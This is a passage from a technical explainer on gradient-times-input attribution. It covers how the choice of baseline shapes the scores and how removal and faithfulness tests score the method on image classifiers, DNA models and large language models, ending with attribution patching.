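| w/2 | −w/2 | w/2 | w · (r − ½) | Mid-grey (r = ½) |
| 0 | −w | w | w · (r − 1) | White (r = 1) |

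All three versions give the same output for every real pixel, but their scores are measured from different baseline colours. With the even split, mid-grey pixels, rather than black ones, get a score of zero. The version a network learns depends on its training. Training pushes B-cos networks to align their weights with important features of the input, which restricts the choice, but ordinary networks are not trained this way.

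The drawback of the encoding is that a user can't apply it to an existing classifier with three input channels without rebuilding at least the first layer. *B-cosification* (2024) describes how to convert conventional networks instead of training new ones from scratch. The conversion keeps their ReLUs because they are compatible with B-cos explanations.

### One-hot inputs

DNA models have the same freedom. In their usual encoding, called one-hot encoding, exactly one of the four inputs at each position (for the bases A, C, G and T) is 1. Adding a constant to all four weights and subtracting it from the bias therefore doesn't change the output for any valid sequence. But it does change the scores:

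| | A | C | G | T | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Mean-normalised | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the base is T, gradient times input gives it a score of 0, 5 or −1, although the neuron outputs 0 in every row. The plain gradient also changes here, unlike under an input shift. The three neurons are different functions, but their outputs differ only on invalid inputs such as (1, 1, 0, 0), so no test on real DNA could distinguish them.

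Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the last row. For a group of inputs that always add up to c (1 for one-hot inputs), they subtract the average weight μ from each weight in the group and add c · μ to the bias. The neuron's sum for an all-zero input then equals the average of its sums for the four bases, so a score measures how a base compares with that average. They warn that without this step, the scores can systematically over- or underestimate some positions relative to others.

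The same normalisation turns any version of the brightness neuron into the one with an even split, which counts from mid-grey.

In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (2023), Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo apply the correction to the gradient instead of the weights. At each position, they subtract the average of the four gradients from each of them. Multiplying by the one-hot input then gives

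gradient for the base present − average gradient of the four bases

This equals the total score at that position with a baseline of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It also removes the dependence on some input shifts. The four corrected gradients sum to zero, so adding the same constant to all four inputs at a position, and adjusting the biases, leaves the position's total score unchanged. The constant can differ between positions, but a shift that differs between the bases at one position can still change the total.

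Majdandzic and colleagues argue that the part of the gradient they remove is unreliable because the training data doesn't constrain it. Valid inputs always add up to 1 at each position, so the network is never trained on inputs with a larger or smaller sum. They measured the angle between the gradient and the directions that keep the sum at 1. The angle exceeded 60 degrees at about 5–15% of positions and 30 degrees at about 20–40%.

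To test the correction, they trained networks on synthetic DNA with known patterns, using 50 random starting points for each design. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the true patterns for both plain gradients and integrated gradients.

This remedy is one of the easiest to apply, since it needs one extra line of code, no data and no retraining. However, it applies only to categorical inputs, and Majdandzic and colleagues caution that it isn't a "magic bullet". The improvement can be slight in individual sequences, and the correction doesn't remove noise from other sources.

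The even baseline is also only one possible choice, and another can give different scores. Suppose A and T each make up 40% of a genome, and C and G 10% each. With these frequencies as the baseline, an A in the table scores 3 − 1.3 = 1.7 instead of 2. Adding 5 to every weight doesn't change this score either, because the frequencies add up to 1.

### What the shift test can't decide

Every baseline that moves with the data passes the shift test, and there are infinitely many of them. If the pixel means move with the data, so do the pixel means plus any fixed picture. That picture could be the hand-drawn cat. For a given digit, one can solve for a baseline that makes gradient times (input − baseline) show the cat, wherever the gradient isn't zero:

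x₀ᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ)

where s is the wanted map. If this baseline moves with the data, the original and the shifted network both show the cat. Their maps are identical, so the method passes.

A method can also pass the shift test without taking into account how the model uses the input. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe a map that assigns the whole output to the first pixel and nothing to the others. They use it to show that very different maps can satisfy the same formal conditions, here that the scores are never negative and add up to the output. This map also passes the shift test, because the shift doesn't change the output.

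Two methods can give different scores even with the same baseline. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, compare two methods whose scores don't change under an input shift if the baseline moves with the data. The methods agree for any sum of differentiable single-feature effects, but not for x₁ · x₂². At (3, 2) the output is 12. With a baseline of zero, both methods divide this between the features, but Baseline Shapley gives 6 to each, while integrated gradients gives 4 to x₁ and 8 to x₂. In simulations with neural networks and a non-zero baseline, Feng and colleagues didn't find the differences excessively large.

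The choice of baseline therefore requires other criteria. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model score close to zero, such as a black image or, for text, an embedding of zeros. Montavon and colleagues also want an output of zero, but at a point as close to the input as possible. Their example for a picture of a building is the same picture with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

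A black image differs from the photograph almost everywhere, so the trees and sky can get credit as well as the building. The blurred image differs only where the building stands, so only those pixels can get credit. Finding the nearest such image requires a separate search for every photograph, which is slow and doesn't always succeed.

Koenen and Wright say that choosing a baseline ideally requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a lender explaining a refusal could compare the applicant with the average applicant or the average borrower. Both baselines shift with the data, but an income that is average among applicants and low among borrowers would score zero with the first baseline and count against the applicant with the second.

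## How well do the scores predict what image classifiers and language models do?

The shift test only compares maps with each other, so it can't show whether a map highlights the features a model relies on. Removal tests check this more directly. The tester ranks the features by score, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a fixed value, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls. A large fall suggests that the model relies on those features. A companion test keeps the highest-ranked features and replaces everything else. If the scores are good, the output should stay high.

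Testers usually repeat this test for different numbers of features and report the area under the curve. The area means little on its own, because replacing almost any part of an input tends to lower the output. A method has to beat the area obtained with random scores.

### The replacement value is also a baseline

The tester has to choose a value to replace each removed feature. If that value is zero, the test measures how much the output falls when features are set to zero, which is what gradient times input estimates. Filling with zeros therefore favours methods that use zero as their baseline.

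The linear neuron with weights (2, −1) and input (1, 0.5) shows the bias. Its gradient times input scores are (2, −0.5) in the original encoding and (0, 0.5) after both features are shifted by −1. The table shows the results of replacing one feature at a time in the shifted encoding.

| Replacement value | Same value in the original encoding | Fall from replacing x₁ | Fall from replacing x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
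| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

The first row matches the scores from the shifted encoding, and the second row matches the scores from the original. A tester who always replaces features with zeros would find each set of scores perfect in its own encoding, although the two sets rank the features in opposite orders. The test can't detect the effect of the shift because the shift also changes which input value zero represents.

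Hesse and colleagues avoided this bias in their masking tests by filling the masked areas with a blurred copy of the image. Gradient times input still beat the plain gradient on three of the four tests.

Replacing features also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall only because the input is unfamiliar, not because the replaced features mattered. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the method of removal matters for seven language models on four English datasets. They kept the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest scores and compared the result with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserved the prediction less well, so 50% is chance level.

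On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% when the remaining tokens were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced with tokens from other examples. On film-review sentences, gradient scores for GPT-2 had a win rate of 52.8% with deletion and 22.0% when the tokens were replaced with a marker for unknown words.

In deletion tests, Basu and Chakraborty found win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method. Fourteen of those 18 used gradient scores, which were often highest for function words at the start of a sentence. They compared "gradient" and "attention" scores but didn't name gradient times input, so their result is mainly a reason not to trust any single removal test.

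### Sensitivity-n on image classifiers

Ancona and colleagues proposed a removal test in 2017 that checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i in S} score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with every feature in S set to zero)

When n = 1, each feature's score must equal the drop in the output from removing that feature alone. The property is completeness with a zero baseline when n equals the number of features.

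No pair of scores can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 for x₁ · x₂ at (3, 2). Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, and so does setting both to zero. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires scores of 6 and 6, while Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 6. Gradient times input satisfies Sensitivity-1 with scores of 6 and 6, and integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity-2 with scores of 3 and 3.

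This conflict disappears in a linear model, because removing several features lowers the output by the sum of their separate effects. The methods that Ancona and colleagues compare all agree on linear models, where they satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n.

They also argue that every non-linear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The function x₁² + x₂² is a counterexample. For this function, removing one feature at a time satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n, and so does integrated gradients. Gradient times input does not satisfy it because it gives each feature a score twice as large as its effect.

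#### The experiment

Since no method can satisfy the property exactly on most networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the sum of a set's scores and the fall in output when they zeroed those features. They repeated this with n ranging from one to about 80% of the features, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. Correlation ignores scale, so the doubled scores for x₁² + x₂² would pass this version of the test.

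The networks included digit classifiers with four different activation functions, a small classifier for colour photographs, Inception v3, and two classifiers of film reviews. Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. The correlation between its summed scores and the change in the network's output fell steadily in every experiment as more features were removed together.

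Gradient times input closely matched Occlusion-1 in some cases. On a fully connected digit classifier with tanh activations, it came closer than any other gradient-based method. The output's slope at a pixel's actual value must therefore have been close to the average slope between that value and zero.

For larger sets of features, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, because these capture more of the interaction between features. On ReLU networks, however, the epsilon rule for layer-wise relevance propagation has no advantage over gradient times input, since the two give the same scores.

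The number of pixels changed can affect which method's scores better predict the output. Ancona and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 0 and set its pixels to zero one by one, in the order each method ranked them. At first, following Occlusion-1's ranking changed the output more, but after about 20 pixels, following integrated gradients' ranking did. Integrated gradients had given high scores to the empty middle of the digit, where the researchers suggest that a single pixel matters little but several together matter a lot.

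Agreement was clearest on a shallow review classifier, where all the methods had nearly the same, almost perfect correlation at nearly every set size. This suggests that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. But on Inception v3, every gradient-based method was poor at predicting whether removing a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

The image test is limited because it "removed" pixels by painting them mid-grey, which suits methods with a zero baseline. It also removed pixels scattered at random, which may leave an object recognisable even when many are gone. The results may not apply to vision transformers, because none of these networks was one.

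### What a score means for a word

In a language model, a token's score is the dot product of its embedding, e, and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding, g:

e · g = Σₖ eₖ gₖ

Another common way to get one number per token is to take the norm (length) of the gradient, √(Σₖ gₖ²). The two methods can rank tokens differently, as these invented two-component examples show.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of the gradient | Gradient times input |
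|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.5 |

The gradient's norm measures how strongly the output responds to the most effective small change in the embedding. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it. The dot product measures only how the output responds when the embedding gets longer or shorter. Token A scores zero because its gradient is at a right angle to its embedding, even though the output is more sensitive to A than to B.

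Changing an embedding's length doesn't turn it into another word's embedding, and shrinking it to zero doesn't delete the word. The model still has a token in that position, but its embedding probably never occurred in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the model's response to such an input shows how it extrapolates, and may not show what the word contributed.

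RMSNorm makes the estimate worse in models such as Llama, because it removes an embedding's length before the first attention layer. For example, both (1, 7) and half of it, (0.5, 3.5), become (0.2, 1.4). The result drops to zero only when the embedding is almost exactly zero, so the slope at the full embedding is a poor guide to that drop. Length still has some effect, because the model also adds the original embedding to the attention layer's output.

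If we add the same vector m to every token embedding and adjust the model so that its output stays the same, each token's score also changes by m · g, where g is the gradient with respect to that token's embedding.

#### Other stand-ins for a missing word

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the end-of-sequence token instead of zero as the baseline for integrated gradients. Its deletion test also replaces deleted tokens with the end-of-sequence token, so the method and the test share a baseline.

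On multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients did worse than replacing each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measuring the effect directly, even though the two methods shared a baseline. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.474 for integrated gradients and 0.341 for direct replacement. Both scores were measured without the attribution graphs that Walker and Ewetz propose, which improved both results.

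Madsen and colleagues instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, to handle missing words. During training, a mask token replaces a varying share of the tokens, and the model learns to reconstruct the original tokens. Because the model is trained on masked inputs, the change in its output when a mask replaces a word is easier to interpret.

A gradient method could also use a mask embedding as its baseline, by computing (e − e_mask) · g. This would define "absent", but the gradient would still be taken at a single point. Madsen and colleagues point out that a gradient predicts the effect of removal only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change, which ordinary training does not encourage.

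### Results on language models

Jantsch and colleagues tested gradient times input on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of task:

- Known 1000 contains factual statements for the model to complete. They kept only those it completed correctly.
- SQuAD v2.0 contains questions about a paragraph. They used questions with answers of one or two words and removed tokens only from the paragraph.
- IMDb contains film reviews. They used 1,000 short ones, half positive and half negative, and removed tokens only from the review.

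The test removes tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, then measures the probability of the correct next token. "Disruption" is the area under the probability curve when the test removes the highest-scored tokens first, so lower is better. "Recovery" is the area when it keeps only the highest-scored tokens, so higher is better. The table shows recovery minus disruption.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
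|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Of the ten entries compared, including random scores, gradient times input ranked seventh on Known 1000 and sixth on SQuAD and IMDb. It was hardly better than random on Known 1000 and IMDb. On SQuAD, it clearly found some of the right tokens, with disruption of 34.07, compared with 50.64 for random scores, and recovery of 63.22, compared with 52.39.

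Even that result didn't carry over to other models. On SQuAD, the total for gradient times input was 2.43 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.17 with Qwen3-4B and 4.79 with Mistral-7B, while random scores got between 0.05 and 1.30. On Known 1000, gradient times input did worse than random for Qwen3-4B and for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On IMDb with Llama-2-7B-Chat, it got −18.54, compared with −1.18 for random scores.

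These results are particularly weak given that the test replaced removed inputs with zeros, which should have favoured gradient times input. The gradient is a more likely cause than the zero baseline. Layer-wise Target Propagation also uses a zero baseline and ends with a dot product between each token's embedding and a vector passed back from the output, but it replaces the ordinary gradient. In the backward pass, it holds the divisors in RMSNorm constant and splits the credit wherever the model multiplies two quantities, much like the LRP rules for transformers.

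A measurement on 200 examples from Known 1000 supports this explanation. Jantsch and colleagues calculated the gap between the summed scores and the output, relative to the size of the output. The average gap was 1.01 for gradient times input and 0.73 for their own method. The gap would be about 1 if the scores cancelled and summed to roughly zero, as RMSNorm tends to make them do.

#### Controlling how many words remain

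A second comparison is more favourable. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) begin by identifying a flaw in an earlier test. That test converted scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, kept each word at random with that probability, and set the rest to zero. A method with higher average scores therefore kept more words, which could improve its result whether or not it had chosen the right ones.

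On film reviews with Llama, the test kept an average of 80 words when using random scores and 19 when using gradient times input. Random scores also did better at preserving the output, 0.132 against 0.086. Huang and Chan correct for this difference in word count by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

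The experiments ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five datasets covering sentiment, yes-or-no questions and free text generation. When the test kept high-scoring words, gradient times input averaged 0.504 on one model and 0.467 on the other, while random scores got 0.427 and 0.365. Gradient times input was the only method among the top three for both models.

Results were mixed when the test removed high-scoring words. Gradient times input averaged 0.878 on the first model, above the 0.779 for random scores, but 0.493 on the second, slightly below the 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best averages, 0.919 and 0.520. Its lead on the first model depends on the yes-or-no questions, where test results exceeded 2. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM and gradient times input both average 0.55 on that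 model.

Results were similar for the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Gradient times input beat random scores in the test that kept words (0.595 to 0.510) but not in the one that removed them (0.372 to 0.377). Huang and Chan take the good results at keeping words as a sign that the method finds the most important words precisely. This is doubtful because, in their own curves, the methods beat random scores only when more than about half the words were kept.

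The test also can't assign a negative contribution to a word that counts against the output, because a probability can't be negative.

An ordinary deletion test on the classification tasks measured how often the predicted label changed as words were removed in steps of 5%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.265 for gradient times input, 0.231 for random scores and 0.286 for Value Zeroing, the best of the established methods. Value Zeroing sets each token's representation to zero in turn and measures the effect. It took 45.2 seconds per film review, compared with 0.63 seconds for gradient times input.

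Another version of the experiment kept the attention weights from the original text fixed while words were removed. Gradient times input was then within 0.002 of the best average for keeping words on both models. Removing a word could no longer change the attention weights, so the test captured less of the non-linear behaviour that a single gradient can miss.

The two studies agree more than their rankings suggest. In both studies, removing the words with the highest gradient times input scores from film reviews did only slightly more damage than removing random words. In both, the method was fast and sometimes informative, but its advantage over random scores depended on the model, the dataset and the test.

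### Replacing the input with a difference between two runs

Researchers who study how a language model works internally often want scores for its attention heads and neurons instead of its input words. A common experiment is activation patching, which runs the model on two texts. It then repeats the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and measures how the output changes. This measures each component's effect exactly, but needs a separate run for each one. In timings by Jantsch and colleagues on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activation patching took about an hour and a half, while their method, which needs only one backward pass, took about two minutes.

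Attribution patching, which Jantsch and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda's work from 2023, estimates all of these changes at once. If a component has activation a in the first run and a′ in the second, the estimate is

change in output ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

with the gradient taken from the first run. This is gradient times input with an activation in place of the input and a′ in place of zero. The sign is reversed because the formula estimates the change in output, not the fall.

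The contribution is measured relative to the second run. Suppose the first text is "The capital of France is", the second is "The capital of Italy is", and f is the score for "Paris". A neuron has activation 3 in the first run and 1 in the second, and its gradient is 0.5. The estimated change in f is (1 − 3) · 0.5 = −1. If we add 10 to this neuron's activation in both runs and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate, the difference stays at −2 and the estimate at −1. Gradient times activation, which uses zero as its baseline, would rise from 1.5 to 6.5.

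This baseline is also an activation that the model produces, unlike an all-zero embedding. But the researcher still has to choose the second text, and that choice determines what the scores can show. A neuron that responds to the word "capital" may have the same activation in both runs, and it would then score zero even if the model's output depends heavily on it. The same neuron could get a large score if the text about France were compared with one about rivers.

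Attribution patching still takes the slope at one point, so it predicts no change for a saturated neuron, even if patching that neuron would lower the output.

#### How accurate it is

Jantsch and colleagues tested attribution patching by ranking all attention heads and neurons, then restoring the highest-ranked ones while setting the rest to zero. The table shows recovery on Known 1000. Values can exceed 100 because zeroing components that lower the correct answer's probability can raise it above the original.

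| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 27.55 | 27.65 | 27.53 | 27.55 |
| Gradient | 27.62 | 28.21 | 27.54 | 27.56 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 120.80 | 41.98 | 51.69 |
| Attention heads ranked by size of activation | 93.43 | 92.58 | 74.12 | 74.29 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.50 | 136.45 | 105.21 | 187.56 |

The gradient alone was almost useless for recovery, and attribution patching did much better on every model. Multiplying by an activation term therefore matters more here than it did for words, perhaps because some neurons are far more active than others. However, ranking the attention heads by the size of their activations did even better on three of the four models.

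Attribution patching did best relative to Layer-wise Target Propagation on GPT-2 Large, an older model. It had higher recovery there on both Known 1000 and a task about identifying the recipient in a sentence, but Layer-wise Target Propagation restored the original probability with fewer components.

The test may understate the accuracy of attribution patching. It sets components to zero, while attribution patching normally estimates the effect of replacing them with activations from another text. Jantsch and colleagues don't specify which baseline they used for attribution patching. If they used activations from another text, the scores estimated the effect of a different change from the one the test made.
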